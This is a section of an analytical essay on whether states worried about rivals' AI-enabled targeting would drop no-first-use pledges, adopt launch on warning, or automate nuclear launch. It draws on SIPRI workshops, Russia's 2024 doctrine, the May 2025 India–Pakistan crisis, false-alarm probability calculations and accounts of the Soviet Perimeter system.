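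## Would an insecure state change its rules for using nuclear weapons?

A state that can't build weapons as fast as its rival's software improves can change its rules for using the weapons it has. These rules, called nuclear doctrine, cover what might lead a government to use nuclear weapons, what it would target, and in what order. Governments publish part of their doctrine to influence rivals but keep the detailed war plans secret.

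A state can change the published part of its nuclear doctrine quickly and easily. *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024) reports that President Putin previewed a new Russian doctrine on 25 September 2024, after several ministries had worked on it for a year. He approved it eight weeks later.

A state will struggle to convince others that it will follow its new rules. Satellites can photograph silos, but they can't show how a government intends to use its missiles. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union publicly promised not to use nuclear weapons first, while its secret plans included a pre-emptive strike. Rivals therefore tend to plan for the worst, and are likely to believe a harsher doctrine more readily than a milder one. A state that dropped a reassuring promise in a crisis might not reassure rivals by making it again.

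### The case for dropping a no-first-use pledge, and the reply

A state with a no-first-use policy pledges to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Only China and India have disavowed first use, according to IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment* (2026).

The argument for dropping the pledge is that waiting becomes too dangerous once a state can no longer count on being able to retaliate. The earlier example of 100 launchers with one warhead each shows how the danger grows. The rival again intercepts 30 per cent of the warheads fired at it. It can locate and destroy 16 per cent of the launchers if they are hard to find, but 81 per cent if AI has exposed them.

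| | Launchers hard to find | Launchers exposed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads that arrive if the state fires first | 70 | 70 |
| Warheads that arrive if the rival strikes first | 59 | 13 |
| Warheads the state loses by waiting | 11 | 57 |
| Chance of being attacked above which the rival does better to strike first | 84% | 19% |

According to Boulanin and colleagues, an expert at one of the SIPRI workshops argued that AI might delay a country's ability to retaliate until its second strike was in effect a "third strike", too late to matter. The same expert thought that American advances had not yet had a major effect on China's policy.

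The pledge also has a drawback if the rival attacks with conventional weapons. Precise missiles could destroy a state's launchers one by one, and if the state kept its word, it still could not use the rest.

The counterargument is that dropping the pledge invites the attack the state fears. Suppose the rival's leaders want as few warheads as possible to land on their country. If they strike the exposed force first, 13 land. If they wait, 70 land if the state attacks and none if it doesn't. Waiting is better only if they think the chance of being attacked is below 13/70, or about 19 per cent. Real leaders would probably need to be much more certain of an attack before striking first, because even 13 warheads would be a catastrophe. But the more exposed the state's force is, the less suspicion it takes to make a first strike look sensible. Vulnerability therefore makes the pledge riskier to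 keep but also more useful, provided the rival believes it.

Dropping a no-first-use pledge gives up little reassurance if the rival already assumes that the state would fire its missiles rather than lose them. But the state may not gain much either. A small arsenal can't destroy enough of a large one to prevent retaliation, so firing first would bring on the disaster the state wanted to avoid. For a state facing a much bigger nuclear power, the case for keeping the pledge therefore seems stronger than the case for dropping it. Such a state would be more tempted to qualify the pledge, for instance by announcing that it would treat a conventional attack on its nuclear forces as a nuclear attack.

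### What China and India are doing

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues described both countries' policies as under stress, and experts at the workshops on East Asia and South Asia openly discussed whether the two countries might abandon them. Neither country has done so. On 16 October 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that China's policy had not changed and would not change, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026).

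*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of a no-first-use policy. In it, China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Read literally, this would forbid a nuclear response even if conventional missiles were destroying China's silos. The promise is clear because it has no exceptions, but a rival may doubt that any government would keep it in that situation.

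China argues that transparency about intentions matters more than transparency about numbers, and it treats its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first as a form of openness. American officials look at the weapons instead. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang 2026) reports both China's restatement of the pledge and American intelligence claims about the missiles in its new silos. Those missiles don't contradict the pledge, since a state might want them only for retaliation, but they would also be useful for a first strike.

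China would like others to promise no first use too. In 1994 it sent the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft no-first-use treaty and exchanged a no-first-use declaration with Russia. So far, it has changed its weapons far more visibly than its rules for using them, and it says it is improving its early warning, its ability to get through missile defences, and the speed and survivability of its forces.

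India repeated its own pledge three days after Li spoke. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament representing India at the same committee, said the government was ready to turn the pledge into a legally binding multilateral agreement.

India faces some pressure to reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The African's *Unpacking India's Evolving Nuclear Strategy Amidst Regional Threats* (2026) mentions analysts who want a review, and explains that a country which makes this promise must make sure its fairly small arsenal can survive a surprise attack. India's traditional arrangements, with authorisation codes at every stage, were secure but not well suited to a rapid response.

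SIPRI thinks India may have deployed 12 warheads, the first time it has counted any Indian warheads as deployed, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). Deployment is compatible with a policy of no first use, because a submarine needs warheads on board to retaliate. But keeping warheads apart from their launchers had been a visible sign that India could not attack at short notice, and deployment weakens that sign.

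India might also change its policy out of confidence. If better sensors and missiles let it destroy most of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, some of its leaders might want the freedom to do so. They might not need to drop India's no-first-use pledge, since it doesn't rule out using conventional weapons to attack nuclear ones. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, say such conventional counterforce could enter the rivalry in future. A no-first-use pledge will reassure a neighbour less as conventional weapons get better at destroying nuclear ones.

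### Russia's wider triggers

A state that never promised not to use nuclear weapons first can widen the range of attacks that might lead it to use them. Russia did this in November 2024. Its previous doctrine, from 2020, allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The new doctrine requires only that such an attack pose a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus.

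The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and AI could affect the other four.

| Condition in the Russian doctrine | How a rival's AI, or Russia's own, could matter |
|---|---|
| "Reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies | Software may help decide whether the data are reliable |
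| Actions against infrastructure that would "disrupt response actions by nuclear forces" | AI-assisted hacking or targeting may damage a network that nuclear forces share |
| Conventional aggression that creates a critical threat | Faster targeting may bring Russia close to defeat sooner |
| "Reliable data" on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the border | Cheap autonomous drones make large raids easier |

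The first condition would allow launch on warning, meaning firing before the incoming missiles land. Russia already had a similar clause on infrastructure in 2020, but the clause on mass air and drone attacks was new.

These conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it, and the president decides. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, about six months after the doctrine took effect, arguably met the condition on infrastructure, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its actual threshold was evidently higher than a broad reading of the doctrine would suggest, at least on that occasion.

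Other governments have used similar language. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 listed attacks on nuclear forces, their command system and their warning sensors among the non-nuclear attacks that might justify a nuclear response. North Korean law also treats threats to the country's nuclear command as grounds for using nuclear weapons.

The war in Ukraine explains Russia's changes better than AI does. The new doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, and the Belfer Center says Putin proposed this to discourage Western military help for Ukraine. The doctrine does not mention AI, though it lists missile defences, precise conventional weapons, hypersonic weapons and uncrewed combat vehicles among the dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter.

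The Chinese white paper names AI, along with outer space and cyberspace, as a field whose military uses pose "new challenges to global strategic stability", but it leaves the no-first-use policy unchanged. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises questions", and that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (Government of India, *High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026)). So none of these three governments officially gives AI as a reason for changing when it would use nuclear weapons. AI may still contribute to such a change indirectly, because it improves several of the weapons on Russia's list.

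### Pakistan's threat of early use

Pakistan is the best precedent for a state that lowers its nuclear threshold because it can't compete in conventional technology. It has long used the threat of nuclear weapons to offset India's stronger conventional forces. In January 2002, after India had mobilised nearly 800,000 troops, General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear programme, said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India seized a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it from within.

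Yusuf, Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, and Zeb argue that these extreme conditions were meant to reassure people who feared that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons early. The threshold later fell. After India developed Cold Start, a concept for quick, limited conventional attacks, Pakistan responded with "full-spectrum deterrence" and Nasr, a short-range nuclear-capable missile, according to Dawn's *Reimagining deterrence, 28 years after Chagai*. An article in War on the Rocks describes the resulting posture as a vow to answer any aggression on Pakistani territory with nuclear options.

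India tested that posture in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 7 May India struck nine sites, including two deeper in Pakistan's Punjab province than any it had attacked since 1971. On the night of 9–10 May it hit at least eleven more, including several air bases. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), both sides made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, then cancelled it.

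According to another War on the Rocks article, India says it called Pakistan's "nuclear bluff". Dawn reports a widespread Pakistani view that nuclear weapons worked, but "only in a limited sense", by preventing a full-scale war. Both accounts can be true, since Pakistan's arsenal did not stop missile and drone strikes but may have helped keep Indian troops from invading. India did not try to seize territory or destroy Pakistan's army, so nobody learned what Pakistan would have done if it had.

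The result should discourage an insecure state from counting on a lower nuclear threshold to protect it from AI-guided precision strikes. Its rival may doubt that it would start a nuclear war over a few damaged runways. If the rival attacks anyway, the state has to carry out a disproportionate threat or reveal that it was bluffing. Pakistan relied on conventional strikes instead, but a state without good conventional options would be in a worse position.

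The crisis was still dangerous. On 9 May American officials received "alarming intelligence" and began pressing for a ceasefire. They have not said what the intelligence was, but the Stimson Center suggests it could have concerned Pakistani preparations to fire ballistic missiles, or possibly a change in nuclear readiness.

### How an attack could cross a threshold nobody saw

Suppose state A is fighting a conventional war against state B, whose nuclear doctrine has a clause like Russia's on attacks that disrupt nuclear forces. A's targeting software identifies a communications centre that directs B's air defences and recommends destroying it. An AI-assisted cyber operation against B's military supply system also spreads into a network the planners know little about. Officers approve both actions as part of the conventional campaign, unaware that the centre and the network also carry orders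 to B's missile crews.

B's commanders lose contact with some of their launchers within an hour. They can't tell why A chose these targets, but they know a rival planning to disarm them would begin in much the same way. Their doctrine already allows nuclear use in this situation. Even if they only move their missiles out of garrison, A may take that as preparation for a launch and start attacking the launchers.

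Careful review would make such a mistake less likely, but a campaign like the American one in Iran, with its 2,000 command-and-control targets, offers many chances for it. If one in a hundred targets in a campaign of that size also served an enemy's nuclear forces, and reviewers caught nine out of ten of these, two would still get through. AI could help by checking every target against a list of nuclear sites, but only if A knew which sites to list, and B has reasons to keep them secret.

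B also has reason to keep its thresholds vague. If it says exactly what it would tolerate, A can safely go up to that limit. Russia's official principles of deterrence include uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. Vague thresholds may discourage more kinds of attack, but they also make it easier for a rival to cross one by accident.

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan met some of these conditions. India hit the Nur Khan air base, which is little more than a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations. India knew how sensitive the area was, so it did not cross this threshold unknowingly. But Indian media later reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared attacks on its command system would follow. The two sides also disagreed about who was escalating. On 8 May India described its drone strikes as a matching response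 to a Pakistani drone attack the night before. Pakistan denied making that attack, so its public saw the Indian strikes as new aggression.

A conversation might clear up such misunderstandings, but in *Escalation Dynamics under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood warns that India and Pakistan don't use their established channels in a crisis. Having time to check the facts also helps. When Indian aircraft bombed Balakot in Pakistan at night in February 2019, some were of a type that Pakistan believed could carry nuclear weapons. Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistan could have taken the raid for a pre-emptive strike. Its leaders waited until daylight to find out what the aircraft had hit, which was little more than trees.

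## Would an insecure state keep its weapons ready to fire sooner?

Pakistan's leaders could wait for daylight in 2019. A government that expects to lose most of its missiles in the first half hour of an attack may think it cannot wait, and may keep them ready to fire before the attack lands. Boulanin and colleagues think more states could react this way than by changing their doctrine. But a leader who plans to fire within minutes has only that long to discover that a warning is false.

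### From separate storage to launch on warning

States can prepare their weapons to different degrees. The times below are rough, because they vary by weapon and country.

| Level of readiness | What the state does | Time needed to fire | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored apart | Keeps warheads in guarded stores, away from the missiles | Hours, up to about a day | An attack on the stores or roads could leave the missiles without warheads |
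| Mated | Mounts the warheads on the missiles | Minutes to hours | Theft, accidents and unauthorised use become easier |
| Dispersed | Sends mobile launchers and submarines out of their bases | Minutes to hours | The move looks like preparation for an attack |
| On alert | Keeps crews at their posts and missiles ready around the clock | Minutes | Crews and equipment wear out, and mistakes leave little time for correction |
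| Launch on warning | Plans to fire on sensor reports, before the attack lands | Whatever the incoming missiles allow | A false alarm can start a war |

Satellites can see launchers leaving a garrison, but they cannot detect a plan to launch on warning. American officials tend to call such a plan "launch under attack", meaning a launch after several independent sensors have confirmed the attack. Su and colleagues find that term misleading because the American missiles would still leave before any incoming warhead exploded.

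A state doesn't have to take these steps in order. A British missile submarine on patrol is dispersed and carries mated warheads, but it doesn't need to fire within minutes because an attacker is unlikely to find it.

### How many minutes are there?

The next table gives an illustrative timeline for an intercontinental missile with a 30-minute flight. The detection and alert times are the Pentagon's figures for China's warning satellites, reported by Korda (2026) in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. The other times are assumptions.

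| Minutes after lift-off | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker's missiles lift off |
| 1.5 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of their engines |
| 3–4 | An alert reaches a command centre |
| 4–12 | Officers check the sensors, and radars pick up the missiles or fail to |
| 12–15 | Advisers brief the leader |
| 15–22 | The leader decides |
| 22–25 | The order goes out, and crews verify it and fire |
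| 25–30 | The missiles get clear of their bases before the first warheads land |

The leader has about seven minutes to decide. If the attacker instead fires from a submarine close to the coast and the flight takes ten minutes, as Geist and Lohn assumed, the leader has no time to decide, because the alert arrives at minute three or four and sending the order, firing and getting clear take another eight minutes.

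India and Pakistan have even less time. A ballistic missile fired at the most efficient angle covers a short range R in roughly √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 690 kilometres or so between Islamabad and New Delhi, that gives about 375 seconds, ignoring air resistance and the time the engine burns.

| Minutes after lift-off | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A missile lifts off near one capital |
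| 1.5 | A satellite as good as China's detects it |
| 3–4 | An alert reaches the other side's command centre |
| A little over 6 | The warhead lands |

Two or three minutes remain to check the alarm, reach the leader, decide and fire. Neither country could rely on launch on warning against the other unless its officers could fire without asking the leadership, even with far better sensors than Boulanin and colleagues found there in 2020. Dispersing launchers in advance is a much more realistic way to protect them. India would have more time against China, whose main cities are thousands of kilometres away.

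### What firing early gains

Launch on warning is attractive because a missile that has left can't be destroyed on the ground. Take the state with 100 launchers again. If it waits, an attack leaves about 19 of them, and about 13 of their warheads get past defences that stop 30 per cent. If half the launchers fire before the attack lands, the result is:

Warheads that arrive = (50 + 50 × 0.19) × 0.7 ≈ 42

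The state could reach its target of 20 warheads either by getting 12 launchers away in time or by building 51 extra launchers.

Launch on warning also gives the rival less reason to attack. If the rival expects only 13 warheads to survive and hit it, it does better to strike first once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 19 per cent. If it expects 42 to hit it, the threshold is about 60 per cent. A state can therefore reasonably believe that launch on warning makes deliberate war less likely.

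But hiding can achieve the same thing. If the state spreads its launchers out so that the rival's chance of locating each one falls from 90 to 45 per cent, about 42 warheads again get through, and no leader has to decide whether to launch in seven minutes. Most states would prefer this if it worked. AI could take this option away, and a state that no longer trusts its hiding places may prepare to fire sooner instead.

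Being able to fire quickly protects a state only against an attack that gives warning. Infrared satellites are good at detecting large rockets but much less useful against drones hidden in trucks, low-flying cruise missiles, or a conventional campaign that destroys launchers a few at a time over several days. A state that feared losing its missiles in these ways would have no clear moment to fire. It might put its forces on alert and keep them there, or fire after losing a certain number of them.

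Launch on warning also helps mostly by deterring an attack. Once the rival's missiles are in the air, launching before they land adds 29 warheads to the retaliation but doesn't stop those missiles. It might destroy some weapons the rival has held back. Apart from that, a leader who waits gives up some revenge but can be certain that the attack is real. Launch on warning is therefore more useful as a threat than as a policy to carry out, and the rival may suspect this.

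### Why a crisis makes a false alarm look true

Waiting is worth most when the alarm is false. The chance of that depends on the warning system, but also on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 100,000, or about once in 11 years. If p is the chance of an attack in a given hour, Bayes' rule gives:

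Chance that an alarm is real = 0.99p / [0.99p + 0.00001(1 − p)]

Suppose that in quiet times the chance of an attack in any given hour, p, is one in ten million. Over ten million such hours, the state should expect one attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, suppose p is one in 10,000. Over ten million such hours, the state should expect 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and still about 100 false alarms, so an alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being real.

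The screens would look identical in quiet times and in the crisis. An officer would almost certainly be right to dismiss the alarm in quiet times, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, but would probably be wrong to dismiss it in the crisis. An hourly chance of one in 10,000 is only about 1.7 per cent over a week, so a leader could think war this week very unlikely and still have good reason to believe the alarm. But about one in eleven alarms in the crisis would be false, and a leader who fired in response to a false alarm would start the war.

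Suppose a state fired on every alarm. In quiet times this would be a terrible policy, because false alarms would be about 100 times as common as attacks. In a month-long crisis, the state would face about a 7 per cent chance of attack and a 0.7 per cent chance of a false alarm, so launch on warning would reduce the total risk of war if it deterred more than a tenth of the attacks the rival would otherwise make. This gives some support to having the option only for emergencies. But switching to it during a crisis could make the rival expect an attack. Nobody knows the real values of these numbers either, and a government that is already afraid will probably choose a high value for p.

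Something close to this happened in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew took the airliner for an attacking fighter, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing. Boulanin and colleagues cite this as an example of people trusting an automated system too little. It also fits the calculation, because the crew was already in a battle and expected an attack, and accurate data did not change their minds.

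### Schelling's burglar

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both may want only for the burglar to leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot and would shoot first in self-defence, so both can have reason to fire even though neither wants a gunfight.

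This fear needs some advantage in shooting first, so it is strongest where a state doubts its second-strike capability.

Raising alert levels can start the same spiral. Suppose state A disperses its launchers because it fears an attack. State B's satellites detect the movement, and B raises its estimate of the hourly chance of attack from one in ten million to one in a million. An alarm in B would now be about 9 per cent likely to be real. B puts its own missiles on alert as a precaution. A sees this and puts the hourly chance of attack at one in 100,000, which makes an alarm in A as likely to be real as false. After one more round, an alarm in B would be 91 per cent likely to be real. Neither side has decided to attack, and each has only reacted to the other's precautions.

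If both states launch on warning, a false alarm on either side can start a war, because the other side will detect the missiles fired in response and launch its own. With the same illustrative system on each side, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month-long crisis roughly doubles, to 1.4 per cent.

Governments can break the spiral by not matching a rival's alert, as Perroots did in 1983. Even if both sides need this restraint, it is riskier for an insecure state, whose forces might not survive if it turned out to be wrong.

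### What AI could improve, and what it could make worse

AI could reduce the number of false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles, or detect when a sensor's readings look like a fault. This last use seems especially valuable because faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms.

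Suppose AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, so that one occurs about every 114 years, and still detects 99 per cent of attacks.

| Chance of an attack in a given hour | Alarm is real, original system | Alarm is real, system with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 99% |

With ten times fewer false alarms, leaders would have ten times fewer occasions to make a mistake. But they would have good reason to believe each false alarm that remained. An alarm from the original system is more likely to be real than false once the chance of attack passes one in 100,000 an hour. With AI, that threshold falls to one in a million, which may be reached when relations are only moderately bad. A state that adopted launch on warning because its warning system had improved could lose some or all of the safety it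 had gained.

Adding a second warning system helps far more than improving the first, provided the two fail independently. If leaders act only when both systems sound an alarm in the same hour, a confirmed alarm in peacetime is about 99.9 per cent likely to be real. But if one false alarm in a hundred comes from a flaw the two systems share, that figure falls to about 49 per cent. The shared flaw would then produce a confirmed false alarm about once in 1,100 years, the same as the assumed rate of real attacks in peacetime. Leaders who thought the systems were independent would be almost certain of an attack when its probability was only about one half.

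AI could also change what leaders believe before any alarm sounds. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). CNN, which broke the story, said the report circulated across the military during the war with Iran and set off plans to act (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The claim was false, and officials found the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

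Boarding a ship is very different from nuclear war, and the public account relies on unnamed sources. But the report arrived during a war in which a secret nuclear shipment would have seemed plausible, much as an alarm does in a crisis. Officers also had time to check the report before they acted, whereas someone deciding whether to launch on warning would have minutes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Shanahan wants intelligence officials to study AI's influence in advance and disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

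Leaders could also count the same error twice. Suppose an AI system analyzing intercepted messages wrongly indicates that a rival is preparing to attack, and leaders raise their estimate of the danger. An hour later a warning system gives a false alarm, and they treat it as confirmation. If both systems used the same faulty data, the alarm provides almost no additional evidence of an attack.

Agahi argues that AI may be good at recognising a missile launch, but that deciding whether it is an attack requires political and military context. A missile test and the start of a war can look the same in the first few minutes. One safeguard suggested at the SIPRI workshops was to keep the people who run warning systems separate from those who authorise a launch, so that someone outside the warning centre can ask whether an attack is plausible.

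### Who keeps weapons ready now

Kristensen and Korda estimate that states kept 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026, a little over half of all deployed warheads. Nearly all belonged to Russia and the United States, with smaller numbers in France and the United Kingdom. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that only Russia and the United States could launch within minutes, and that the French and British forces were not permanently on alert. The two accounts may differ because they are based on different definitions of alert, since France and the United Kingdom both keep armed submarines at sea.

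Russia and the United States have argued for decades that they need this readiness because a few missiles with several warheads each could destroy many of their silos. The argument long predates modern AI. It applies mainly to silos, which have known locations, and much less to submarines.

China is making the biggest change. The Pentagon says China is developing an "early-warning counterstrike" capability, which is close to launch on warning. Korda reports that the Pentagon believes Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds, and that large ground radars can probably confirm the alert in time for China to fire before the warheads land. In December 2024, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon took this as a sign that China could rapidly launch several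 silo-based missiles, as an early-warning counterstrike would require, and expected more such training through the rest of the decade.

Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads is. This makes sense because more warheads could serve several purposes, but satellites that raise an alert within four minutes are most useful to a state that wants to move or fire its missiles before an attack arrives.

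Chinese officials have said little about this. In September 2026, China acknowledged for the first time what it keeps in its desert silos, five years after Western satellites revealed them, according to Jutarnji list's *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026). But Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired rocket force officer, as saying in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed.

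China probably can't keep most of its nuclear force ready to fire sooner yet. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists hasn't found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm the Pentagon's figure of more than 100 missiles in the new silos. If that figure is right, and China has at most 34 deployed warheads, at least two thirds of those missiles have no warhead in normal times. The Pentagon also reports that corruption left some silos with faulty lids. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, also sees real limits on the force's readiness.

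There are signs, though, that China is moving toward higher readiness. American officials think it may put warheads on the missiles of a few mobile battalions during peacetime exercises, and that one submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry warheads too.

Launch on warning could lead China to break its no-first-use pledge by mistake. If China fired because of a false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons even though its leaders thought they were retaliating. The same would be true if the incoming missiles were real but carried conventional warheads, which sensors can't reliably tell apart from nuclear ones in flight.

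India now puts some missiles in sealed canisters, which lets crews mount the warheads in advance and keep the missiles ready on their trucks. According to Su and colleagues, some analysts see this as preparation for launch on warning. It could equally be a way to get missiles out of their bases before an attack. Kristensen and Korda think India may also have begun to send a single submarine on occasional patrols with warheads aboard.

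There is less evidence on Pakistan. Boulanin and colleagues reported in 2020 that Pakistan was moving away from storing warheads separately from their delivery systems as it developed nuclear weapons for use at sea. Kristensen and Korda still counted no deployed Pakistani warheads in January 2026, and described the sea-based weapons as in development and testing. Pakistan may be able to join warheads and delivery systems quickly even if it keeps them apart in peacetime.

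### Would fear of AI be enough?

The SIPRI workshop participants doubted that fear of AI would raise alert levels unless relations were already deteriorating badly. The calculation above gives one reason to agree with them. In quiet times almost every alarm is false, so a state that plans to fire on warning accepts a large risk of launching by mistake to guard against a very unlikely attack.

The historical record mostly fits this too. The Soviet Union shortened its launch times when it feared American technology, but the Reagan administration's hostility also alarmed it. India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory in February 2019, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons. If air strikes don't lead a government to raise its nuclear alert, a rival's new AI software probably won't either.

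China is a harder case for the workshop view because it is building the means to launch on warning in peacetime. Zhang attributes China's nuclear build-up mainly to fear that American attack weapons and missile defences could deprive it of a reliable way to strike back. SIPRI described a similar reaction, with AI as one possible part of the threat. But Zhang also argues that China has always shaped its force around whichever country its leaders regard as the main enemy, and that they chose the United States in the years after 2011. China's leaders already had reason to worry about American technology before then, but they kept a small force. On this account, they came to see a known weakness as urgent because of political rivalry with the United States.

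Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the evidence, which comes from a New York Times reporter's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

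A faster American decision would not shorten the missiles' flight time, so China would have the same warning after launch. But China might have less time before launch to notice preparations and move its launchers. Someone who believed the 90-second figure would therefore want the launchers dispersed and the warheads mounted before a crisis began.

These studies are evidence of what researchers fear, not of what China's leaders have decided. Zhang writes that China settled the scale of its new force during military reforms in 2015–16, and it began building the desert silos around 2020. Fear of AI can't explain much of a buildup that began so early, but it could make China less willing to slow down, or lead it to start keeping warheads on its missiles sooner.

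The workshop participants also separated AI from the state of relations, which may be impossible. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that growing differences in perception shape the nuclear relationship between China and the United States more than deliberate strategy does. A government that distrusts a rival will assume the worst about its AI, and that assumption will deepen the distrust. Relations between several nuclear-armed states have worsened since the workshops, so the condition the participants set is easier to meet than it was in 2020.

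Their view therefore seems right about a sudden order to raise the alert, which a government would be unlikely to give over AI alone. It is less convincing about building warning satellites, radars and silos, which a state can do over many years without a crisis. Once China has these, it could move to launch on warning by mounting warheads it already owns. Boulanin and colleagues estimate that its force could be ready in less than a day.

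## Would an insecure state let a machine launch its weapons?

Missiles that can fire within minutes are useless if nobody can give the order. An attack might kill the leaders first, or arrive too fast for them to decide. A state that fears this could automate more of the steps between the first warning and the launch and, at the extreme, let a machine launch the weapons.

### Degrees of automation

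Nuclear forces have relied on automation for decades. A ballistic missile steers itself after launch, and Boulanin and colleagues note that missile defences generally have an automatic mode for when people would have no time to respond. The degrees of automation below differ in how much of the decision to use nuclear weapons they automate.

| Degree | What the machine does | Who makes the final decision | Example |
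|---|---|---|---|
| Automated warning | Detects a launch and raises the alarm | The leader | Oko, the Soviet satellite system behind the false alarm of 1983 |
| AI advice | Works out what kind of attack is under way and recommends a reply | The leader | Manual mode in a proposed American system |
| Automatic transmission | Carries an order to the missiles | The leader, who has already decided | Rockets that broadcast launch orders |
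| Transfer of authority | Detects that the leaders have fallen silent | Subordinates | Perimeter, in the most detailed accounts |
| Automated launch | Detects an attack and fires | Nobody, once the system is on | Perimeter, in some other accounts; automatic mode in the proposed American system |

A transfer of authority leaves the decision with people, but a machine may determine when that authority passes to them. Only the last row describes fully automated launch. Even there, people build the system, set its conditions and switch it on, but they give up the chance to refuse once they can see what has happened.

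### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, in 1985. Boulanin and colleagues' account draws on a history by the journalist David Hoffman. Its main steps are:

1. Leaders who fear an attack switch the system on.
2. The system checks whether a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil. Its sensors reportedly measure shaking, light, radioactivity and air pressure.
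3. If one has, the system checks its communications link to the General Staff's war room. A working link means that leaders who can order retaliation are probably alive, so the system does nothing.
4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If they decide to retaliate, command rockets broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Accounts conflict on what sets Perimeter off. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) says that the system treats a loss of contact with the leadership as a decapitation strike, and does not mention a nuclear explosion. If that is correct, a power failure or a cyberattack could set the system off while it was switched on. In SIPRI's account, the sensors would also have to detect a nuclear explosion.

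Accounts also conflict on who makes the last decision. SIPRI and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, say the people in the bunker do. But Lowther and McGiffin say that losing contact leads straight to the launch of the command rockets. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary from a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, also says Perimeter launches its command rocket automatically. These accounts may partly describe different stages, since nobody else may need to approve anything once a command rocket is in the air. SIPRI's version deserves more weight because Hoffman researched the system for a book, while APLN cites a short article on a military news site. But Perimeter is secret, so outsiders can't settle the question.

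Perimeter was reportedly intended partly to reduce the risk that Soviet leaders would launch on a false alarm. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if a real attack killed everyone in the Kremlin.

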